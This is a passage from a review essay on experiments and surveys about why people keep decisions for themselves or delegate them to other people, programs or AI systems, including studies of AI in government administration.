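Subtracting one row from another gives the values of independence and power. Independence is the premium against a person minus the premium against a program acting for a person. It was −1.1 points in France and −12.1 in Japan. Power is the premium against a program acting for a person minus the premium against a program alone. It was 5.9 points in France and −9.5 in Japan. None of these four figures differs significantly from zero at the 5 per cent level. Self-reliance is the whole premium against a program alone, which was large and statistically significant in both countries.

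Ferreira and colleagues had expected all three motives to matter. Their result counts against the idea that people object mainly to being dominated, because people who did should have paid more to keep a decision from a person than from a program. The Japanese principals paid about twice as much to keep it from the program. The agents were strangers, so the closeness that made some Hong Kong children content with a mother's choice can't explain the difference.

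"Self-reliance" may be too definite a name for what the researchers measured. They identified it by elimination, so it includes anything that makes people keep a decision rather than delegate it to a program. They ran extra treatments to check whether people disliked leaving things to chance, and found no significant sign of it. But some principals may have enjoyed the task or misunderstood the complicated rules. The program also chose its effort at random, so these results are weak evidence of how people would treat a program that was good at the job.

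The finding about independence conflicts with another experiment. Ferreira and colleagues report that Neri and Rommeswinkel found that independence was a motive, but that power and having a choice at all were not. In that experiment, participants said before choosing what they would pay to have their own choice carried out. In the French and Japanese experiment, principals settled on a project and an effort whether or not they would end up in charge. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the desire to carry out a decision already made may crowd out the desire to be free from interference. If they are right, a council that has drawn up its budget may resist an AI system for a different reason than a council that has not started.

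Power over others contributed little in both experiments, which fits the earlier finding by Lammers and colleagues that people want power mainly for the autonomy it brings. Gidseg's players, however, paid to be able to change a partner's earnings. Ferreira and colleagues warn against concluding that nobody wants power, because their design left out the status and recognition that power brings outside the laboratory.

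### Losing control and gaining it

If people resent losing control in particular, they should demand more to give up some control than they would pay to gain the same amount. Korting tested this in an experiment modelled on electricity contracts. Some American utilities offer to pay households for the right to switch off their air conditioners remotely when the grid is under strain. Across 32 such programmes, an average of only 9.4 per cent of households took part. In surveys and focus groups, people often say they do not want the company to control them, but also that they do not trust it.

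In Korting's experiment, 180 students searched for words in a grid and earned $1 for each word. They had 30 seconds but could pay for 60, which roughly doubled the number of words they found. On average they were willing to pay $2.66 for the extra time. They then faced a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of being able to buy the time for $1.25 and a 20 per cent chance of not being able to buy it. Korting asked for the highest fixed price at which they would prefer a guaranteed option to buy the time to the gamble.

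Someone who does not value control for its own sake should name the average of $1.25 and what the time is worth to her, weighted by the probabilities. For the average participant, this is

0.8 × $1.25 + 0.2 × $2.66 = $1.53

Korting's prediction allowed for people's tendency to give small probabilities too much weight, which would raise their offers. Participants still offered 29 cents more than predicted, a premium of 17 per cent. No other person would have taken over the decision, so they cannot have been paying for power over anyone or out of distrust of a delegate. Doubling the chance of losing the option from 20 to 40 per cent raised the premium to 32 per cent, and doubling the stakes instead raised it to 21 per cent. Part of the premium may reflect a general tendency to overpay, since participants also offered 8 per cent too much in a version that never took the option away. Subtracting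 this from the original 17 per cent leaves a premium of 9 per cent.

The version that kept the option open raised its price in the unlucky cases. If the higher price was more than a participant would pay, she would end up with 30 seconds either way. Yet participants tended to prefer this version if the higher price was close to what they would pay. Many said they liked to keep the option of upgrading, even at an unattractive price. When the price was clearly too high, the preference disappeared. Similarly, a right to appeal against an automated decision may do little to reassure people who cannot afford to use it.

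To compare losing control with gaining it, Korting randomly assigned each participant a gamble and offered to swap it for one with twice or half the chance of losing the option. Some participants said how much money they would want in return for less control, and others said how much they would pay for more. Korting found only limited evidence that the endowment effect was stronger for these gambles than for purely financial lotteries.

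This fits poorly with the claim that humans are hardwired to resent losing control. The students valued control, but losing it seems to have mattered more than gaining it only in the way that losing money matters more than gaining it. However, they had held their option for only a few minutes, and it concerned half a minute of a word game. Reactance theory applies only when people believe a freedom is theirs, and that belief may take longer to form. Korting had also dropped another 137 people for reasons such as inattention and inconsistent answers, which makes the measurements cleaner but the sample less typical.

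### People who pay not to choose

Freundt and colleagues used a simpler method to find out how many people value choice for its own sake. In two online surveys, they offered 1,422 people a series of choices between two lotteries. Lottery A always gave a 25 per cent chance of 600 points and a 75 per cent chance of 1,600. Lottery B gave equal chances of 600 points and a larger prize, which the researchers adjusted until the person liked both lotteries equally. Someone who cares only about the average payout would like them equally when the larger prize is 2,100, because both lotteries then pay an average of 1,350.

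Each person then learned that one of these two lotteries would determine her pay. She could choose between them herself or let an anonymous participant choose for her. Sometimes she had to pay to choose, and sometimes she received a bonus for choosing. Since she liked the lotteries equally, the delegate's skill could not make her better or worse off, so any payment in either direction must have been for the choosing itself.

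On average, people would give up 67 points, or 5 per cent of the lottery's expected value, to choose for themselves. But this average includes people with opposite preferences: 53.8 per cent would give up points to choose, 27.1 per cent would give up points to have somebody else choose, and 19.1 per cent were indifferent. Those who wanted to choose would give up 14 per cent of the lottery's value on average, and those who wanted to avoid choosing would give up 9 per cent.

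Carelessness does not explain why a minority paid to avoid choosing. Among the half of participants whose first-stage answers were most consistent, 22 per cent still did so. In a repeat of the experiment with Swiss students in a laboratory, 23 per cent paid to avoid choosing, 32 per cent were indifferent and 46 per cent paid to choose. The method also seems to have found lotteries that people liked equally, since those who ended up choosing for themselves split almost evenly between the two.

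The percentages in the table below all compare the premium with the value at stake, but the researchers calculated them in different ways, so small differences between them mean little.

| Experiment | What people were avoiding | Average premium | People with a positive premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and colleagues | Another person's decision | 16.7% | 83% |
| Owens and colleagues | Relying on another person's answer | 8–15% | Not given here |
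| Ferreira and colleagues | A decision by a person or a program | 13–25% | 89% |
| Korting, basic gamble | A chance of losing the option | 17% | 76% |
| Freundt and colleagues | Another person's choice | 5% | 54% |

Freundt and colleagues think their premium is smaller because their method excludes other motives more completely. This is plausible, but a choice between two things one likes equally also matters very little. The sums were tiny too, with 67 points worth less than seven pence. People may care more about deciding when the options differ and they can take credit for picking the better one.

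If more than a quarter of people will pay to avoid a choice, then not everyone wants to make every decision themselves. A universal need for control could still exist, just as everybody needs food but may pay to avoid another meal right after eating. Freundt and colleagues point out that their method measures the value of one additional choice, which may depend on how much choice a person already has in daily life. Someone who makes decisions all day at work might gladly hand over one more and still object to losing them all. The finding is also compatible with self-determination theory, because a person who pays somebody else to choose is doing what she wants and so keeps her autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense.

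How much people were willing to pay to make the choice themselves had no significant relation to their scores on a standard scale of the desire for control, how much control they felt they had over their lives, or how far they trusted others. Surveys that ask people how much they like being in charge may therefore poorly predict who will refuse to delegate. Men paid more on average, as did people who described themselves as willing to take risks.

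### A person or a coin

Freundt and colleagues also gave 195 people the option of letting a coin toss decide between the lotteries. The average premium fell from 67 points to 33, and among the most consistent participants it was 15, not statistically distinguishable from zero. People evidently minded a stranger's choice more than a coin toss, even though neither could make them worse off. This supports the view that people dislike being subject to others, though Ferreira and colleagues found no evidence of that dislike.

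A difference between the two experiments might explain their conflicting results. The principals in France and Japan had worked out how they would run a project, so handing it over to either a person or a program meant abandoning their plan. The online participants had no reason to prefer either lottery, so they had no plan to abandon. Self-reliance may therefore have mattered less to them, and a dislike of being subject to another person may have mattered more. Nobody has yet tested this explanation with an experiment that varies both whether participants have a plan of their own and whether they hand the decision to a person or a program.

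The results of the coin experiment may also reflect people's attitudes to chance. Some people like to leave a choice to chance, and Freundt and colleagues cite Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), who found that 29 per cent of participants would pay to do so. Those who paid to avoid choosing may have been using the stranger to randomise the choice, and those who paid to choose may have disliked chance rather than valued control. Freundt and colleagues accept that they cannot separate these explanations, although attitudes to chance do not easily explain why people paid more to avoid the stranger than the coin.

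### Unwelcome decisions

People want to be rid of some decisions. In *Shifting the Blame*, Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012) let volunteers choose between a fair and an unfair division of money, or pass the choice to another participant who stood to gain as much from the unfair division as they did. Delegating shifted the blame, as measured by whom the remaining participants punished, and this was a strong reason to delegate. Some volunteers delegated even when nobody could punish them, perhaps because they did not want to feel responsible.

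This may also be why Bartling, Fehr and Herz found a smaller premium when the principal's gain was the agent's loss. They suggest that the premium could become negative if making the decision meant treating somebody badly enough. A health minister might fight to keep the decision about where to build a new hospital, but be glad to let an AI system decide which old one to close. The closed hospital's patients might object more strongly than the minister, because they would have lost their hospital and would have nobody to hold responsible.

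## Experiments on handing decisions to AI systems

A manager who refuses to let an AI system choose new staff may distrust machines, or she may be just as unwilling to let a capable colleague choose. Many people give up money to make a decision themselves rather than leave it to someone else, so the manager's refusal alone does not show that she objects to AI.

When volunteers can choose only between an algorithm and their own judgement, an experiment cannot show whether those who reject the algorithm object to it or to giving up the decision. Experiments that offer a choice between an algorithm and a human expert do not test the desire for control, because someone else decides either way. A patient who prefers a doctor's diagnosis to a machine's, for example, would not be making the diagnosis herself with either one. To separate the two objections, researchers need to measure how willing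 people are to hand the same decision to a human and to an AI when they could also keep it.

Suppose 60 out of 100 volunteers refuse to delegate to an AI system. If only 20 would refuse an equally skilled human, the other 40 refuse because the delegate is a machine. If 70 would refuse the human, the volunteers prefer the machine, and the 60 refusals show only that many of them want to decide for themselves or think they would do better.

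### People who refuse both

*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments with real payments. Participants stated separately how willing they were to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent. One experiment was about hiring, which involves judging people, and the other was about forecasting, which is more analytical. The experiments also differed in the number of decisions.

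Participants delegated too little to both the AI and the human agent, even when they knew that the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that algorithm aversion may have less to do with distrust of AI than with a general preference for making one's own decisions. They recommend that efforts to get people to use algorithms address concerns about control as well as trust.

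This is the most direct evidence that people who turn down an AI delegate are not mainly objecting to AI. If they were, they should have turned down the AI more often than the human. The evidence that they were protecting their control is weaker. A participant who hears that an agent usually outperforms people may still overconfidently believe she is an exception. Participants also considered both agents, so they may have compared the two in a way that a manager offered only one would not.

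A preference for deciding oneself also cannot explain why people were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, since both would have taken over the decision. Candrian and Scherer (2022), in *Rise of the machines*, point to the social risk of delegating to a person. A colleague who takes over a decision may abuse the trust, think less of whoever asked for help or expect a favour in return. People may not expect any of this from software.

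The social-risk explanation fits the finding by Freundt and colleagues that people paid more to avoid handing a choice to a stranger than to a coin toss. It fits less well with the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, in which Japanese participants paid about twice as much to avoid handing a decision to a program as to a person, even though the program chose its effort at random. If social risk is the reason, the AI's advantage depends on people believing that it does not act for someone else. The advantage could disappear if the AI belonged to an employer or a ministry with its own interests.

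People's reluctance to use an algorithm also depends on what they would gain by using it. *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, an earlier study by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, varied the money participants could earn by ceding control to an algorithm. This shows how large an incentive each person needs, which a single yes-or-no question cannot. Information about the algorithm's accuracy made participants more willing to rely on it, but the effect depended on the incentive.

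### Handing over an uncomfortable choice

In some cases people would rather not decide at all. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) describes two online studies with 5,639 participants, who chose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers had preselected the net, so participants who wanted to help more children had to switch. They modelled this on the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram so that it kills fewer people.

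Participants could make the choice themselves or delegate it. Some could delegate to an AI, and others to another participant, whose own choice would then count for both. The researchers gave no details about how either delegate would decide, and people who delegated never learned the outcome. In the first study, and for part of the second study's sample, the researchers paid the donation for one participant in ten. The rest of that sample knew that their choice was hypothetical.

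Significantly more people delegated when the delegate they were offered was an AI. The first study, which had 800 participants, mostly students, found this both when people chose which donation to make and when they chose which of two donations to destroy. The second study found the same preference in a representative sample. Each person was offered only one delegate, so the result cannot have come from people comparing delegates side by side.

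Hüholt and Szech found evidence that people delegated partly to shift responsibility, as Bartling and Fischbacher had found with human delegates. Participants also rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, particularly if the donation was real. They seem to have adjusted their opinion of the AI to justify using it, which was easier because they knew so little about it. Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, similarly report that people who attributed more responsibility to an AI were more likely to involve it in a decision about transferring money. This is only a correlation, and some people may have assigned the responsibility afterwards to excuse what they had done.

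The experiment shows that many people will use a machine to avoid a difficult moral choice, despite any dislike they have of machines making such decisions. But the donation did not affect the participants' own pay, and they may have had little wish to control it, so the experiment cannot show how they would treat a decision about their own lives.

That dislike appears more often when people judge from the outside. Hüholt and Szech cite work by Bigman and Gray in which people objected to machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the results were good. Bigman and Gray attribute this to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. Hüholt and Szech also describe a study in which Freisinger and Schneider asked people about a fictional decision to lay off staff. People deciding on their own behalf were more inclined to delegate to an AI than people deciding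 for someone else. Those affected by the decision preferred that a human make it, at least when the decision-maker was not acting for someone else.

An official may therefore be glad to hand a decision to an AI system, while the people affected want a human to make it, even though they never had control of it themselves.

### What makes people prefer the machine

A meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants examined when people prefer AI to a human. According to MIT Sloan's press release about the research, *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), they do so when they think the AI is more capable than humans and that the decision need not take account of individual circumstances. If either condition fails, they tend to prefer the human. Patients may thus prefer a doctor even when an AI system identifies skin cancer more accurately, because they feel that medical decisions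 require understanding their particular case.

Neither condition concerns control. A patient who wants a doctor to see her as an individual may be happy to let the doctor make every decision. This suggests that much of what researchers call algorithm aversion is separate from a dislike of delegating, though a person could have both. The need for personalisation may also depend on a person's role. A job applicant wants somebody to recognise her individual qualities, while the manager who delegates the hiring decision might care only about getting a good employee.

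The preference for humans also varies between countries. MIT Sloan reports that aversion to AI was stronger in countries with more education and internet use, and that people were more favourable to AI in countries with low unemployment. The education result does not confirm Turing's guess that intellectual people would feel most threatened by thinking machines. Educated people within a country may not be more averse, because better-educated countries differ from others in many ways, including how much their citizens have read about AI.

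Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, measured how people trade control for better results. An investor might have to choose between a human adviser who earns her 5 per cent and lets her veto any purchase, and an algorithm that earns her 7 per cent but gives her no veto. If she picks the adviser, she may want the veto or just a human. To separate these reasons, the researchers ran three experiments on finance and romance, with 841 participants in total, and varied how much control and benefit the human and the algorithm each offered.

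Schaap and colleagues found only limited evidence that people avoid algorithms by default. Both control and benefits influenced the choice, and their relative importance depended on the context. They also criticise earlier research in which volunteers learned less about the algorithm's expertise or accuracy than about the human's, since this favours the human.

People's willingness to give up some control for better results is evidence against an aversion that overrides everything else, but a need can be innate and still be outweighed. Schaap has suggested a different innate tendency. Discussing a 2023 study that preceded these experiments, he says in AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023) that people are "hard-wired to choose the solution that works out best for us". He expects them to choose algorithms more often as algorithms improve.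 That forecast is plausible, but experiments on adults cannot show that this tendency is innate either.

Choosing an AI does not guarantee that people will like its decisions. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), participants chose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute money. More than 60 per cent chose the algorithm, and concern about biased humans did not explain this preference. Yet participants rated human decisions more favourably than the algorithm's. Their ratings depended mainly on their material interests and ideals of fairness. They tolerated decisions that differed from their own ideals if some principle of fairness could explain them, but reacted very negatively when none could.

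This experiment offers some support for the Reddit scenario in which people come to resent an AI they had trusted. But the strongest complaints were about unprincipled decisions, which people could reasonably object to no matter who made them. Neither option let participants decide for themselves, so the lower ratings for the algorithm are not evidence that they missed having control.

### The right to overrule

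The experiments so far mostly treat delegation as all or nothing, but in practice people often keep the right to change a system's decisions. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoid algorithms they have seen make mistakes, and named this algorithm aversion. Their paper *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) tested the effect of letting people change an algorithm's output. Participants were significantly more willing to use an imperfect algorithm for forecasts when they could make small adjustments to its output, and their forecasts improved as a result.

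Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a different task. Their 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would hire in a given hour, from information such as the weather and the time of day. They could earn up to £5 for accuracy. They also learned that a computer model was available whose predictions were off by 80 bikes on average.

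One group chose between using the model's predictions unchanged for all 20 rounds and making their own without seeing the model's. A second group had the same choice, except that those who used the model could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes. A third group saw the model's predictions and could change them as much as they liked. Within each group, some participants also saw graphs of how the model used the weather and the other information.

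Participants were significantly more likely to choose the model when they could adjust it by up to 50 bikes. The graphs made a small difference that was not statistically significant. If people mainly feared a machine they did not understand, an explanation should have helped more. But only 180 of the participants had to choose whether to use the model, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the graphs.

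People may also have wanted the right to adjust because it was useful. Most changes to the model's predictions made them less accurate, but 68 participants outperformed the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. Fifty bikes is more than half of the model's average error. A participant who thought the model had overlooked something could therefore have wanted the right to correct it simply to earn a larger bonus.

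An experiment on pricing shows the financial value of overruling even more clearly. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), 300 participants played firms that competed in pairs. Each pair sold the same product to 60 simulated customers, who bought from the cheaper firm and would pay at most 4. If both firms charged 4, they split the customers and earned 4 × 30 = 120 each. A firm that cut its price to 3 while its rival charged 4 got every customer and earned 3 × 60 = 180.

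The researchers offered some participants an algorithm that had learned to keep prices high. It charged 4 as long as both firms had charged 4 in the previous round. If the rival undercut it, it charged 1, and it went back to 4 after both firms had charged 1. Each round had a 95 per cent chance of leading to another. Over two rounds, a rival who cooperated with the algorithm could expect

120 + 0.95 × 120 = 234

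while a rival who undercut it once and then charged 1 could expect

180 + 0.95 × 30 = 208.5

so cooperation paid better. A third of the participants had no algorithm, a third could hand over their pricing for a whole game, and a third could have the algorithm recommend prices that they were free to override. In the two groups that had the option, between 45 and 86 per cent adopted the algorithm, depending on the group and on which of the five games they were playing. More adopted it when they could override it.

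This could reflect a preference for keeping control, but it could also reflect a profit motive, because a participant with the right to override could let the algorithm set high prices and then undercut a rival. Many participants overrode it, and prices fell. By the last game, prices were significantly lower in both groups with the algorithm than in the group without it. Adoption also declined over time in both of these groups, probably because participants learned that the algorithm was less profitable than it could have been if everyone had followed it.

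The decline in delegation is consistent with the idea that resistance to delegating is a habit that fades with good results, because the results here were disappointing. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* describes research on repeated games in which willingness to delegate depended on experience and personal benefit, rather than simply on a stable preference for or against AI.

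### Does a token right suffice?

A government that wants people to accept an AI system might hope to satisfy them with a right that changes very little. The subtitle of the 2018 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues encourages this hope by saying that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can "(even slightly) modify them". But even slight modifications give people some real influence. For the right to preserve the algorithm's advantage, people must value having it but seldom use it badly.

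They did use it badly in an experiment on negotiation. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Players had different private valuations of the colours, so a trade could benefit both sides. In each of three games, players had a different kind of help from the same AI model, which negotiated better than people did in this setting. An "Advisor" suggested offers that the player could reject, a "Coach" commented on the player's own offer, and a "Delegate" acted for the player. Players could also ignore the help and act alone on any turn.

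When asked which they preferred, 44 per cent of players chose the Advisor and 19 per cent the Delegate. Yet groups earned significantly more in total only when they had access to the Delegate. The AI's proposals were better than the players' own in all three games, but players with an Advisor or a Coach often changed or ignored them. Since the underlying model was the same, the Delegate's advantage came from the fact that players could not change its proposals.

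The players were not necessarily choosing control over money, because they may not have known how much they were giving up. Part of the Delegate's benefit went to other people. Players who acted without help earned 21.6 per cent more when others used it, while the evidence that those who delegated gained individually was only suggestive. A player could therefore prefer the Advisor without noticing any loss, even though that choice left the group worse off.

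So a right to overrule makes people more willing to use an AI system, but they may use it to undo the system's good decisions. If officials made the right purely symbolic to prevent this, it would probably stop reassuring people once they found out. The bicycle and negotiation experiments were too short to show how people react when they use a right for years and discover that it never changed anything. Korting's students, though, stopped caring about an option once its price was clearly too high.

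### Reacting to a prediction

An AI system can also threaten people's sense of freedom by predicting their choices, even if it makes no decisions for them. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) tested this in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* using the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how much money to give another. They trained an AI tool on earlier players' decisions and used it to predict what each new player would give.

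Players who saw the prediction before deciding gave less than players who got no prediction. In another version, an earlier participant acted as a "human overseer" who decided whether the player saw the prediction. Players gave the least when the overseer had chosen to withhold it.

Reactance could explain both results. People may want to prove a machine wrong when they learn that it has predicted their generosity, and may resent a stranger who has kept the prediction from them. If so, the stranger's interference provoked a stronger reaction than the machine's prediction did. This fits the finding that people are more reluctant to delegate to a human than to an AI.

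But in this game, players who gave less also kept more money, so they may have used the prediction or the overseer as an excuse to be selfish. A game in which defying the prediction cost players money would be a better test of reactance. The result still suggests that people may see a human overseer as one more person interfering with them, even though regulators often recommend human oversight to protect people's autonomy.

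### What people want AI agents to do

AI agents can now carry out tasks with many steps, such as booking and paying for a trip. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults, all of whom had used AI, which tasks they would want to automate. Each person considered one task from each of nine areas of life, which gives 2,601 answers across 45 tasks, or about 58 per task.

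People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than physical health, mental health and professional tasks. They wanted more automation if they trusted the agent, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less if they thought automation would make the activity less fulfilling. Privacy concerns varied widely between areas, but they were not associated with the wish to automate once the researchers controlled for the other factors.

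In their own words, participants often described arrangements where the AI would do much of the work and a person would stay involved or have the final say. Wheeler and colleagues also cite an audit of 844 work tasks in 104 US occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary.

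These answers could reflect a wish for control, but a final check is also a sensible precaution with an agent that might book the wrong flight. The concern about fulfilment is harder to explain by the quality of the result. A person who likes cooking loses an activity she enjoys when an agent plans her dinner, even if the dinner is excellent, but this could bother her without any general aversion to letting others decide. The survey covered imagined tasks, and all the respondents had used AI, so it may understate the reluctance of people who avoid it.

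### Handovers that cost little and end soon

The stakes in these experiments were small. The bicycle forecasters could lose part of a £5 bonus, and the choice between donations involved $5 or $7 that was not the participants' own. If people care more about control when more is at stake, the experiments understate their reluctance to delegate. But high stakes might also make people more willing to accept a better decision-maker, as patients do when they agree to surgery. The studies of AI delegates do not show which effect is stronger.

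The handovers were also brief. Even in the strictest version of the pricing experiment, participants could take back their pricing when a game ended. Each round had a 95 per cent chance of being followed by another, so a game lasted 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20 rounds on average. The negotiators could act for themselves on any turn. These experiments therefore don't show that people would let an AI system run their business permanently.

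A permanent handover might meet more resistance because it removes the chance to correct a mistake. But the speed-limit experiment by Laurin and colleagues suggests that people may accept a loss more readily when it is certain. Researchers could test these possibilities by asking volunteers to delegate a recurring decision to a human or an AI for several weeks, and allowing only some of them to take the decision back.

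## Surveys and survey experiments on AI in government

Volunteers in the delegation experiments could keep or delegate a decision that was theirs, but a citizen usually has no such decision to give away when her tax office adopts an AI system. If she feels she has lost control, she must have lost something else, such as her share in the public's collective control, the chance to argue with a person, or her confidence that someone answerable to voters is in charge.

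Political scientists often describe government as a chain of delegation. Voters delegate to a parliament, parliament to ministers and ministers to officials, who may now delegate to an AI system that a company built. Principal-agent theory analyses each link, where a principal gives an agent a task but cannot fully observe how the agent does it. Principals want capable agents, yet an agent who knows far more than the principal is hard to check or overrule.

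Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply this theory to AI and treat the public as the ultimate principal. They identify three problems. Assessability concerns whether people can understand how the system reaches its decisions. Dependency concerns whether the government could still take the work back, which becomes difficult once it has dismissed the staff who knew how to do it. Contestability concerns whether someone can challenge a decision and get it changed.

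They predict "failure by success", in which an AI system works well at first, so people trust it and the government uses it more widely. The three problems then become more visible, and the public turns against the system. This resembles the Reddit scenario, except that people turn against the AI because they can no longer understand, reverse or challenge its decisions. Someone who didn't value control for its own sake would still have good reason to object to that.

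### Five versions of the same office

Wuttke and colleagues recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through the online panel Prolific and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each participant read short descriptions of how the country handles tax returns, welfare applications and bail. The researchers randomly assigned one of five versions of each description. One version described human officials who worked slowly and made some mistakes. Another described an AI system that was faster and more consistent. The other three described the same advantages of AI but added a long warning about dependency, contestability or assessability.

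In the tax version of the dependency warning, the office has laid off so many auditors that nobody can find out why the AI keeps mishandling the returns of self-employed people. In the contestability warning, officials approve the AI's assessments without checking them, the AI also reviews the first objection, and a citizen has to file a lawsuit to reach a human. In the assessability warning, the manufacturer refuses to disclose how the system works, and critics suspect it is more lenient with the wealthy.

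After each description, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with two statements about trust in government and two about control. One of the control statements was "In this country, we are losing control over the important decisions of government". The other was that "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". The table shows the averages across the three subjects.

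| Version | Trust in government | Perceived loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency warning | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and contestability warning | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and assessability warning | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading only about the AI's benefits raised trust by half a point but also raised perceived loss of control by 0.36 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen reader of the benefits version would report greater loss of control than a randomly chosen reader of the human version about 57 per cent of the time. For a reader of the dependency warning, the figure is about 74 per cent.

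The rise among participants who read only praise of the AI is the experiment's best evidence for an aversion to handing control to machines. It occurred even though the comparison text on human decision-making stressed delays, errors and inconsistent decisions. But Wuttke and colleagues did not predict this result in their preregistration, so it needs replication more than their main findings do. They call it robust in all three areas, which slightly overstates the evidence for welfare. The increase there was 0.23 points (95 per cent interval −0.01 to 0.46), compared with 0.43 for bail and 0.35 for tax.

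The increase was largest for bail, where the AI was described as only giving each defendant a risk score for a court to use. It was smaller for welfare, where the AI was described as processing every application and applying the eligibility rules itself. The differences between the three areas are too uncertain to interpret with confidence, but they do not suggest that people feel less control the more authority an AI has. People may care more about how serious the decision is than about whether the AI advises an official or replaces one.

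A pre-test with 301 other participants suggests why praise alone could have this effect. The researchers asked whether the government could still function effectively without AI. Compared with people who read about human officials, those who read only about the AI's benefits scored 0.81 points higher on the belief that it could not. The explicit dependency warning raised this belief by 1.57 points. Some readers evidently worked out that a government which processes everything with AI will come to rely on it, so their sense of lost control may have been a reasonable inference from the description.

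Wuttke and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people find the impersonal nature of AI alien whatever it does. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations, but adding a version in which a private firm with human clerks took over the same work would help. If participants felt a similar loss of control, the cause would probably be outsourcing or dependence, whereas a much smaller loss would point more towards the use of AI.

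### Warnings that supply the answer

The three warnings had much larger effects than the praise, but they also contained most of what the researchers then asked about. The dependency warning about tax describes an authority "at the mercy of the AI system". The contestability warning attributes the most important decisions to "an anonymous machine", and one of the control statements is about "anonymous forces". A participant who accepted that description could hardly disagree with the statement, so her answer would repeat what she had just read without showing whether it upset her.

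The warnings also contain plenty of bad news that has little to do with control, including layoffs, errors and possible discrimination. Any equally long account of a failing public service might have lowered trust. Wuttke and colleagues did not include a warning about an AI system with some other fault, such as running far over budget, or a warning about human officials whose decisions nobody could appeal. Without such comparisons, it's hard to say how much of the effect comes from losing control, from AI or from bad government in general.

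Still, all the participants who read a warning had also read about the benefits, either faster refunds or faster emergency payments. On average, they trusted the government less than those who read about slow human officials did. The results were again weakest in welfare, where only the assessability warning clearly reduced trust. Quicker payments to people in urgent need may have partly offset the effects of the other two warnings.

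Participants also said whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount. Among those who had read about human officials, 45.4 per cent wanted more, compared with 23 per cent of those who had read the benefits-only version. The state in the benefits-only version already uses AI for the task, so many people may have thought it used enough, and the lower figure does not necessarily show resistance. After reading the warnings, between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent wanted less AI, compared with roughly a fifth of the other two groups combined.

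The paper also gives 45.4 per cent as the share of people in the human version whose perceived loss of control was above the scale's midpoint. That share rises to 81.6 per cent after the dependency warning. Using the same figure for two different measures looks like a copying error, but it could be a coincidence, because rough calculations from the paper's statistical models give about 44 per cent for the first measure and 47 per cent for the second. The paper is a May 2025 working paper, and the University of Bamberg's *Neueste Publikationen*, which lists new work by Jungherr, does not include a journal version that might settle the question.

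The experiment has other limits. The panel resembled the British population in age, sex and political affiliation, but its members had volunteered to take surveys for money. The cases were hypothetical. Participants imagined a country and then answered questions about "this country", and it is unclear whether they had the imagined country or the real one in mind. The averages in the table compare people who read different versions, whereas "failure by success" requires people's opinions to change over time. The experiment shows that people judge AI in government more harshly when they hear about these problems, but not that a working system would eventually make the problems obvious to them.

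### Working for an algorithm

King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes another experiment, in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to receive tasks from either a human manager or an algorithm. Weeks later, they asked the workers about using AI in areas of public policy such as policing, welfare and education.

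Working under the algorithm significantly affected people's job satisfaction and performance, but neither good nor bad experiences changed their views on AI in government. This is some evidence against the idea that political opposition comes from a personal feeling about losing control, since workers who had a bad experience under the algorithm should then have become more hostile to automated government.

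But the result doesn't rule out a connection. Online workers expect to take instructions and can leave when the task is done, so they may not have felt that the algorithm took any control from them. People may also see little resemblance between a program that assigns small tasks and one that decides whether they receive housing benefit.

The workers who read expert commentary on benefits such as accuracy and consistency became more supportive of AI in government, even if they had started out sceptical. Those who read about risks such as racial bias became less supportive. The differences were still present days later. Their opposition therefore seems to rest at least partly on beliefs about how well and how fairly AI systems work. An innate aversion could also respond to information, since people have to learn of a threat before they can react to it, but reading that AI is accurate should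 do little to reduce that aversion.

### People who do not want more say

Wuttke and colleagues describe perceived control as one of the foundations of democratic legitimacy. Older research casts doubt on how much control citizens want. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that many Americans do not want a larger part in government. In their account, most people care about few policies and dislike watching politicians argue. They would happily leave decisions to others whom they could trust not to act out of self-interest. They want democratic controls to exist but prefer not to use them often.

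On this view, demands for more popular control are largely defensive. A voter who suspects that politicians are enriching themselves may call for referendums when she really wants honest politicians. Someone who says she does not want more influence may also have given up on a system she thinks is rigged, so she is not necessarily content to let others decide.

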